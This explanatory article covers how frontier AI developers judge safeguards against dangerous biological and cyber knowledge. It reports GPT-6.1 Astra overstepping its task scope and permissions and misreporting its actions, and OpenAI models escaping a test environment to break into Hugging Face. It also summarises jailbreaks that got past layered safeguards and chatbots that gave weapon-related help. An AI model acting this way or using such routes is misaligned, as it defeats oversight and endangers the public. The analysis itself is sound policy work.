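# Who decides whether a frontier AI model's safeguards against dangerous knowledge are good enough

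## How a developer decides that a model may be released

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude or Google DeepMind's Gemini. The abilities that let these models write software, plan experiments and explain almost any subject can also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Developers therefore add safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Usually, the company that built the model judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable before release. It does so under a safety framework, a policy it writes and publishes itself on which capabilities require which safeguards before release.

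### Dangerous knowledge and its ordinary uses

Most of the knowledge at issue is the practical help that an experienced colleague gives when an experiment fails, and very little of it consists of secret instructions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes biological tests that cover, among other things, troubleshooting laboratory processes and ordering materials over the internet. Vaccine researchers need that sort of help all the time. Legitimate and harmful uses overlap even more in computer security, because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it.

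This knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses, and the wording of a request seldom reveals which one the person intends. A model that refused every request with a conceivable harmful use would be useless to biologists and security teams. Developers therefore have to allow some requests about ordinary science and refuse others, and each sets the limit slightly differently.

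One way to narrow the problem is by severity. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

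The other filter is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. Measured uplift depends on which tools are chosen for comparison. OpenAI measures biological uplift for novices against the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. A new model that adds little to last year's chatbots can still show large uplift against any of these. A fixed baseline seems right, because otherwise each release would raise the baseline for the next and no model would ever look dangerous.

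### The layers a request meets

Before any system reads a question about a dangerous pathogen, the developer can look at the account that sent it. The developer can check the user's identity, limit what new customers may do, and try to stop banned people from signing up again. It can also give vetted users a model with fewer refusals, an arrangement called trusted access. Anthropic's log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 that put access controls first among four layers. The plan is no longer current, but it still describes clearly how the layers fit together.

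Next, a separate, smaller AI system called a classifier checks the request. It blocks requests or answers that it classifies as dangerous. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it because its developer trained it to, which is known as model-level refusal. Developers can also try to remove the knowledge from the model, and OpenAI lists filtering the training data and "unlearning" among its options.

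A classifier scores the answer while the model writes it. In Anthropic's 2024 design, the classifier updates the score with each new fragment of text, so the system can react before the answer is finished. Slower checks that use more compute begin after the answer has gone out. Anthropic planned to have a lightweight model scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model, with human reviewers for the hard cases. The developer can then ban the user, and OpenAI also lists channels to law enforcement.

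The later checks exist largely because of jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. In its notes on a 2025 revision, Anthropic judged that large numbers of users were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. When staff find a jailbreak, they retrain the classifiers against it, and the developer can measure how quickly they do so.

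OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the usual reason for stacking safeguards: if one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert somebody. Stacking works to the extent that the layers fail independently. A request that misleads the main model about its purpose may well mislead a classifier trained on similar examples, so four layers protect less than four independent ones would. Stacking also depends on the model staying on the developer's computers. Google DeepMind points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the files that make it work, may be able to remove its safeguards, which is why all three frameworks also cover theft of the weights.

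### One release from test to publication

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The governing text was version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, though by August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported. (In July OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

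Under that framework, a release begins with capability tests. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best settings and tools they have, to find out what an attacker could get from it if the safeguards failed. Every covered model goes through automated tests, which are proxies for what it can actually do. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the automated results leave doubt, the company can order what it calls a deep dive, which may be expert probing, a laboratory study, or an assessment by an outside tester.

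Staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework demands stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels:

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
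| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal |

The framework calls for a holistic judgement on all the evidence rather than reliance on a single score. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, as with GPT-5's biological rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported preliminary signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received.

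Staff then choose safeguards. They list the plausible ways the harm could happen, match each with one or more safeguards, and decide how to measure those safeguards and what result counts as a pass. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument about malicious users: that they cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not misuse the model.

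Someone then has to test the safeguards by attacking them. Useful measures include how much effort a hired attacker needs for each success, how many jailbreaks turn up in real use, how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on, but dropped this method as flawed. A model's refusal to answer a standard test question is little evidence of how it will respond to a determined person's fiftieth attempt. The findings go into a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence.

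The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI instructs the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while dealing with severe risks. The chief executive or a designee then decides.

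As the last step, developers normally publish a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out the same day as Astra and reported that the model met the Critical threshold and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of the tests, the results and the reasons for the decision, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Outside experts who disagree with those reasons will often first read them when the model is already in use.

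Astra also exposed a gap in the rules. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but the framework doesn't define that standard. The company had expected to update the framework before it had a model that strong. So OpenAI had to decide what would be good enough for Astra and also judge whether Astra had it, and it released the model two days after announcing the rating. A written threshold settles little if the framework doesn't define sufficient safeguards for models that reach it. The protections weren't necessarily weak, though. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which suggests it was a serious measure.

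By November, OpenAI required a safety review when a model moved from research to use by its own employees, and another before public release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are low enough. A reviewer can check and dispute these arguments.

### Who signs off, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept "any residual risks". The same leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair for one-year terms, and may decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board oversees leadership through its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and review decisions. The board may reverse a decision where necessary.

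The strength of that check in practice is unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" holds an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The framework itself lets the board step in but doesn't require anyone to get the committee's consent first, so a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. In a November blog post, which doesn't amend the policy, OpenAI wrote more loosely that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations. The status of the staff who support this process is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

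OpenAI decides whether to involve outsiders. It will work with independent testers on capabilities or safeguards if it deems that a release warrants it and if suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinions, which become part of the evidence. Outside experts have no right to see a model before release or to receive an answer from the company.

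Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (8 July 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The two then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board. Both bodies must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose much of the risk.

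Anthropic publishes this assessment as a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models together. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it also publishes a separate analysis of that model. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly unredacted report and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. The Trust can demand a review at any time.

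The review's weaknesses are that it comes late and is required only in limited cases. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust and have 30 days to comment, but executives have already approved it by then. Anthropic says it would like to move the review earlier and may later require this. A review is compulsory only if two conditions are both met: the model could largely automate AI research or has dramatically sped it up, and the public version of the report leaves out important information. A model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities would not trigger one. None of the policy's four capability thresholds covers cyberattacks, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track.

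Anthropic has also changed what the policy promises. In the first version, of September 2023, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which it does not commit to adopting alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world will be less safe. That may well be true, but any company in a race can make the same argument at any time. Anthropic seems to have recognized this, since the policy requires the board and the Trust to approve any decision that relies on this argument.

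Under version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind releases a model to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The governance section is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures, and it doesn't say who holds those responsibilities. The framework mentions no board or trust with the power to overrule a release. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed", and aims to tell governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new lower tier of thresholds and the tighter security as improvements, but criticises the governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgement. The criticism seems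 fair, because even if Google's process is excellent, outsiders have no way to know.

### Three judgements in "acceptable risk"

A company that declares the risk of a release acceptable has answered three questions: what the model can do, how well the safeguards hold, and how much risk the benefits are worth. The first two are technical. People constantly disagree about them because the tests are crude and attackers are inventive, but better evidence should reduce the disagreement. The third is a value judgment that evidence alone cannot settle.

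In a hypothetical case, Hanna and Joseph sit on a company's safety group and have read the same reports. Both believe that the model could give a would-be attacker substantial help. They also believe that the safeguards would stop nearly everyone who tried to get it, leaving a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the release leads to an attack that kills a million people. And they agree that the release would save 2,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research.

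Hanna multiplies the one in 10,000 chance of an attack by a million deaths and gets 100 expected deaths a year. The model would save 2,000 lives, so she votes to release it. Joseph does the same calculation but votes against release, because he counts a million deaths at once as far worse than a million separate ones and thinks a company shouldn't expose people to that risk without their consent. Hanna could answer his first objection by persuading him that a death in such an attack is less than twenty times as bad as a death from disease, but his objection about consent would remain. More testing could raise or lower the one in 10,000 estimate, but it can't settle whether to weigh the deaths as Hanna or Joseph does.

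OpenAI's procedure nearly separates these questions. One report covers what the model can do, another covers how well the safeguards work, and the chief executive accepts the remaining risk. But before the chief executive decides, the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which depends on both measurement and preference. Google DeepMind describes mitigations proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic is the most open about making this kind of judgment. Each of its Risk Reports must explain whether, and why, the company believes that the benefits justify the risks.

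None of the three frameworks gives a probability of disaster that its company would tolerate, though European rules now require developers to define acceptable risk. If a critic shows that a safeguard sometimes fails, a company that hasn't set a number, or at least stated some rule, can reply that it had allowed for some failures.

All three companies allow the argument that a release adds little danger because another developer's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards for this reason if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires the extra approvals in this case. Google DeepMind considers what rivals offer as one factor among several and requires no additional signature.

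Outsiders mainly work on technical questions, such as when a company asks them to measure a capability or try to break a safeguard. Anthropic's reviewers can also comment publicly on the overall level of risk, but the two executives still make the decision. No developer gives the people who would bear the risk, or anyone who represents them, a vote on whether it is worth taking.

### The Seoul commitments

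This division of labour dates from May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to set its own thresholds, with input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. The thresholds would mark the point at which a model's severe risks became intolerable unless adequately reduced. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. The commitments were voluntary, and they created no body to approve the thresholds or check whether a model had crossed them.

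METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had proposed policies of this type before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic had adopted one in September 2023. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, a few days before the meeting. After the summit, governments expected the industry to do what only a few laboratories had done. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, counts twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act in part to these company frameworks.

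## OpenAI's own rulings on GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 under a stricter biological rating than its evidence required. Nearly fourteen months later, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its instructions and misreported what it had done. OpenAI made both decisions by its own standards, and the public learned the reasons from the company or the press.

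### A High rating without proof

GPT-5 includes a fast model that answers most questions and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, that reasons through hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI described the model as "on the cusp" of this ability and said it took the precaution mainly so that safeguards would already be running if later updates were more capable. It had done the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a tool that automates everyday tasks. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) reported that safety researchers thought the tool might help novices create biological threats.

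GPT-5's results on OpenAI's own biological tests were mixed. It beat the median expert's 22.1% on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but fell short of the median PhD scientist's 42% on repairing faulty versions of published laboratory protocols. On obscure practical questions about every stage of making a biological weapon, it scored above the 80th percentile of PhD scientists but below the experts' consensus answers. All five tests were sets of questions, so none showed whether a novice with GPT-5 could make anything.

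SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also tested the model before release. Its scores were close to those of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model:

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5 (reasoning model) | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |

The experts answered only questions in their own specialities, and both models still beat them easily. But ChatGPT agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as High, so o3 had come out without that rating despite scoring about as well as GPT-5. The main change between o3 and GPT-5 was how much doubt OpenAI would accept. That change was probably wise, since an unnecessary High rating means some questions are blocked, while a missed one could lead to a great many deaths. Still, a company that adopts a rating as a precaution can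 also drop it without learning anything new about the model.

### What the rating required

After the Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating, OpenAI had to choose safeguards to match. It planned for attacks by both the novice described in the official threshold and a trained expert who wants help creating or modifying a known threat. The second scenario lies outside the threshold, but experts had raised it while OpenAI was working out how an attack might happen.

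OpenAI then sorted biological requests into three classes. It trained GPT-5 to refuse all help with weaponisation, which has almost no legitimate use. The model may give only general answers to requests for practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, which OpenAI classes as high-risk dual use even when the purpose is a vaccine. Ordinary scientific explanation is low-risk, and the model may provide it freely. Earlier models either helped or refused, depending on what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond according to whether its own answer would be safe, so it can explain a sensitive subject in outline and leave out the practical details.

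Two further AI systems monitor the conversation. A fast classifier picks out anything about biology and passes it to a reasoning model, which classifies the answer and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI ran this pair on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version. Automated systems and human specialists also scanned conversations for accounts to ban. Businesses that build products on GPT-5 might have to give each of their users an identifier, so OpenAI could block one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme for vetted laboratories, in which the model would answer dual-use questions in detail but still refuse to help with weaponisation.

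### How the safeguards did in tests

GPT-5 gave a safe response to 92.1% of a set of hard prompts that biologists wrote to break it, compared with 82.9% for o3. In separate tests, the first classifier caught 96% of biological content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. OpenAI took both monitoring figures from its tests of ChatGPT agent and did not repeat those tests for GPT-5.

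As a rough illustration, suppose these rates held for a single attacker's prompts and the layers failed independently. The model would answer unsafely 7.9% of the time, and the two monitors together would miss about a fifth of those answers, so roughly 1.5% of attempts, or one in 65, would succeed. The true rate for hard prompts could be higher, because the layers may fail on the same prompts, and the rate for ordinary requests is surely far lower. Even one in 65 is good odds for someone who can keep trying, so the safeguards depend heavily on banning the account early. OpenAI reasoned similarly, expecting that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent questions, which would give its staff time to notice.

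Several groups attacked the system before release. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours on it and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI thought three of them contained information of practical use for a weapon, but concluded that its monitor would have blocked those three. Participants in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 good jailbreak reports, just under 1%. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours and found partial weaknesses, along with a possible way past the monitoring that made the answers much worse.

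The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had better access than the others, including to the design of the monitoring system and OpenAI's unpublished policy on biological content. It found several jailbreaks that got past the model's own refusals, including one that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card, but argued that anyone who developed such an attack in practice would have set off numerous alerts and been banned.

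OpenAI accepted that someone might find a universal jailbreak after release. It considered the risk small enough because finding one would be hard, attempts could lead to a ban, and the company could respond quickly to any jailbreak that became public. The last reason is the weakest, since it doesn't apply to attackers who keep a jailbreak secret.

### The Wall Street Journal's report

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into what happened once people were using the model (the date is from CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). Its sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other laboratories, as well as policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

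Hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The chatbot gave some of them instructions simple enough for a high-school student. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons.

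The Journal also reported that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, and that OpenAI nevertheless lowered the model's risk rating that autumn, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would hinder health researchers.

The executives had a point about refusals. Digital Trends adds that Anthropic's restrictions reportedly hampered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. But in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had defended its safeguards partly by saying that its policy was conservative and more likely to block harmless questions than to let dangerous ones through. If executives then pressed for fewer refusals, they weakened that defence, and the company should have reassessed the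 risk under the new policy.

Antena 3's long Romanian retelling of *WSJ* reporting describes individual cases. One user asked how to alter a virus so that an outbreak would resist the vaccine. Another wanted to make the poison ricin, received detailed instructions, and later wrote of intending to kill their parents. OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, and no federal law required it to.

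OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or plans that could hurt people, and evaluates every model before release. She added that OpenAI can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. The company says it notifies the authorities when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. These statements are consistent with the Journal's account, because a company can disrupt an attempt after the user has already received an answer. Someone who obtained instructions for a poison and then named intended victims would seem to meet the company's test for notifying the authorities, although OpenAI may have had undisclosed reasons to doubt the threat.

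It is unclear how badly this reflects on GPT-5's biological safeguards. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, so a few hundred users are a tiny fraction, and there is no public count of how many received dangerous answers. People who knew of similar conversations with rival chatbots couldn't tell real plots from users testing the limits, and the same doubt probably applies to many of the ChatGPT users. The dates are also uncertain, which matters because GPT-5 and its safeguards only arrived in August 2025. Pearl places the exchanges in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they continued from that summer onwards.

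Most of the cases in the Journal's report involve poisons, but OpenAI built its High safeguards around biological threats that could cause mass harm. Its category of high-risk dual-use biology covers only agents that replicate themselves, and poisons don't replicate. The Preparedness Framework was never meant to track crimes such as a man poisoning his parents. So the report is good evidence that ChatGPT gave people dangerous instructions, but weaker evidence that the defences against a biological catastrophe failed. The question about vaccine resistance is the most troubling case because it concerns a contagious disease.

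### Which rating OpenAI lowered

OpenAI's public documents show no reduction in GPT-5's biological rating. When the company edited the system card on 24 April 2026, about half a year after the reported downgrade, it added a section on monitoring the model's reasoning and left the High rating in place. ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' web pages, found the precautionary wording on OpenAI's GPT-5 page unchanged in September 2026.

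According to Digital Trends, OpenAI also treats the later GPT-5.6 family as High in biology and chemistry. When OpenAI updated that family in August 2026, it applied the safeguards from the original GPT-5.6 system card.

So the Journal's sources were probably talking about something else, most likely an internal assessment of the risk that remained once the safeguards were working. An employee could easily call either that assessment or the capability rating a "risk rating". It's also possible that OpenAI lowered the High rating internally and restored it without announcing either change, or that the sources were mistaken. The accounts in The Decoder and elsewhere don't identify the rating or give its old and new levels, and OpenAI's reported replies are about refusals, tests and bans.

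If the first explanation is right, the rating's formal requirements stayed in force, but OpenAI became less worried about what was getting past them. The published documents would look the same whether OpenAI had an excellent reason, such as a better monitor, or had just grown used to a small, steady number of bad answers.

### A senator asks about GPT-6 Astra

A week after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess the safety and risks of its models, Scripps News reported. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face that summer.

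Any agency that took up the offer would first need to know what risk standard OpenAI had used to clear Astra, because the framework didn't define one for Critical models. In OpenAI's public response, spokesman Nate Evans called the Hugging Face incident an important moment for AI safety and pointed to the company's detailed report on what had happened and what it was changing. That was a reasonable answer about the break-in, but it didn't explain how OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to sell.

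Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation the same day. He wanted details of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents of models "going rogue". His questions, too, were mainly about how OpenAI had lost control of models during testing. Both senators asked their questions after Astra had gone on sale.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

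Eighteen days after the senators' letters, OpenAI announced that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it didn't reliably stay within the scope of its task and its permissions, and didn't communicate properly with users about the work it had done.

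These faults matter most when a model works as an agent, operating a computer on somebody's behalf. The Journal, which broke the story, reported that GPT-6.1 would proceed without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, thought this sounded more like a botched product than a model with a new tendency to go rogue. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) is harsher. Its main finding is that the model had failed its safety and alignment tests, including those on honesty.

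Jain described a trade-off behind the failure. Users dislike agents that give up at the first obstacle, so developers train them to persist, but an agent that persists too much treats a missing permission as another obstacle. GPT-6.1 gave up less easily than earlier models, but that improvement seems to have made it worse at respecting boundaries.

The faults that stopped the release did not involve dangerous knowledge. A model could refuse every question about pathogens and still delete a customer's files without asking. The faults also fall outside the capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI stopped the release under what Jain called an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". The company therefore can and does block a model when no published threshold requires it to. It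 had used the same discretion to release GPT-6 Astra.

The veto is evidence that safety staff can stop a launch. OpenAI gave up a planned release and made the embarrassing public admission that a new model was in some ways worse than its predecessor. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, because paying customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its orders and then gives a false account of its work. Commercial interest and safety can conflict over dangerous biology, where the customer who gets a forbidden answer is satisfied and the harm falls on other people. A veto of a popular, well-behaved model with poor biological safeguards would be much stronger evidence of how OpenAI handles such a conflict.

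A New York Times investigation published the next day, and reprinted by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), described a conflict with the opposite outcome. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives that the company was doing too little about security. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so that models could be released on time. OpenAI also at first dismissed security flaws found by independent researchers, though the company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reports.

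The two stories are compatible, since the warnings came before the summer's disaster and the veto came after it, and OpenAI may have learned from what happened. But outsiders can't easily judge, because they depend on the company to announce its vetoes and on leaks to reveal the warnings it ignored.

### What an outsider could verify

Scientists who welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 complained that they couldn't examine it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for British journalists, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said it was "great news" that a company would stop a release. He also argued that outsiders need some way to find out how the company made the decision, and that such choices shouldn't rest on a voluntary process alone. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by scope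 and authorisation. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody asks whether a carmaker may sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. AI developers do have a similar duty to make their products safe. Regulators and rival engineers can take a car apart to check it, but Baronchelli noted that nobody could tell from the information OpenAI had released how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm.

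Outsiders could check much of the GPT-5 decision. OpenAI published its reasons, many of its scores and a list of the risks it thought remained. SecureBio, FAR.AI and the British institute had done their own tests and could have objected if OpenAI had misdescribed their results. Once the model was public, any competent researcher could attack it and see how it responded. Cisco's researchers attacked the major chatbots, including ChatGPT, and got past the safeguards within five turns of conversation, according to Digital Trends.

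The parts the Journal later wrote about were much harder to check. OpenAI kept the full Safeguards Report private, saying some details could help attackers. Only the company could see how many users had asked for a weapon, what they had received and how long it took to ban them. An outside tester can estimate how often a jailbreak works, but not how often people use one. Even the change of rating, which should have been easy to confirm, depends on unnamed sources.

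OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, so outsiders can't check how often it exceeded its permissions, whether it was worse than GPT-6 Astra, or how far it fell short of OpenAI's standard for release. The cancelled release also doesn't show whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the model, which the company decides separately.

Evidence for OpenAI's veto of GPT-6.1 Astra would help outsiders judge the next model, even if an unnecessary veto does the public little harm. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and a successor can pass either because the developer fixed the faults or because it lowered the passing standard. Barez warned of a third possibility, that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without fixing the cause. Outside researchers could begin to distinguish these possibilities if they had GPT-6.1's scores and the pass mark. Publishing them would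 have given attackers no useful information, so OpenAI can't justify withholding them with the argument it uses for its biological safeguards.

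## Biosecurity scientists who judged the safeguards too weak

In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test an unreleased chatbot. The chatbot explained how to alter a notorious pathogen to resist known treatments, and then how to release it to cause the most casualties with the least chance of getting caught. Relman said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. The New York Times published his account in late April 2026, and The Star ran the same investigation as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

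### What the scientists could tell the public

Relman wouldn't name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The date doesn't identify it, because the big developers released several models that summer. He also asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics, for fear of inspiring an attack. Withholding the pathogen's name does the public almost no harm, but without the chatbot's name, other experts can't check whether the added safeguards work or whether Relman judged them fairly. Naming the chatbot might have drawn attackers to it, though the company would have had less reason to worry about that if it trusted the added safeguards.

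The company doesn't seem to have been required to answer Relman. The Times mentioned no right to a formal reply or to a say in the release, and OpenAI's framework, for example, gives outside experts neither. Relman could report what he found, and the company then chose what to change. The agreement still allowed him to tell a newspaper months later, in general terms, that the changes were inadequate.

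Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, has kept testing the leading chatbots. He gave the Times some of his conversations and named the products involved. Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to the cattle or pork industries. ChatGPT refused to model how biological material would spread through the air, but then modelled it for pollen over a large city. Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents, which Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt to people fairly easily. He withheld other chats that he considered too dangerous to share.

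Esvelt's warnings sometimes led to changes. He said Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular agricultural threat. When the Times asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but suggested continuing with an earlier version of the model, which then detailed the conditions in which the pathogen would destroy the most crops. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company had designed Claude to suggest older models because they were less likely to give harmful information. That may be true on average, but in this case the older model answered a question that the newer one had refused.

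### Whether public facts can add up to uplift

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied that the chats didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google's biologists reviewed Esvelt's Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, and concluded that the information was publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the example about airborne spread didn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do damage. Sanderford distinguished between text that sounds plausible and what a person would need to act.

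The claim about public information is probably true of most of the chats, but a model can provide uplift without revealing anything secret. It can find the relevant facts among thousands of papers, put them in order, adapt them to the equipment someone has and suggest why an attempt failed. A scientist in the Midwest, who asked the Times not to name him, received 8,000 words from Google's Deep Research tool on making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He thought the answer was partly wrong but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Every correct statement in it may have already been in a journal, but a beginner would have had to find and understand the articles.

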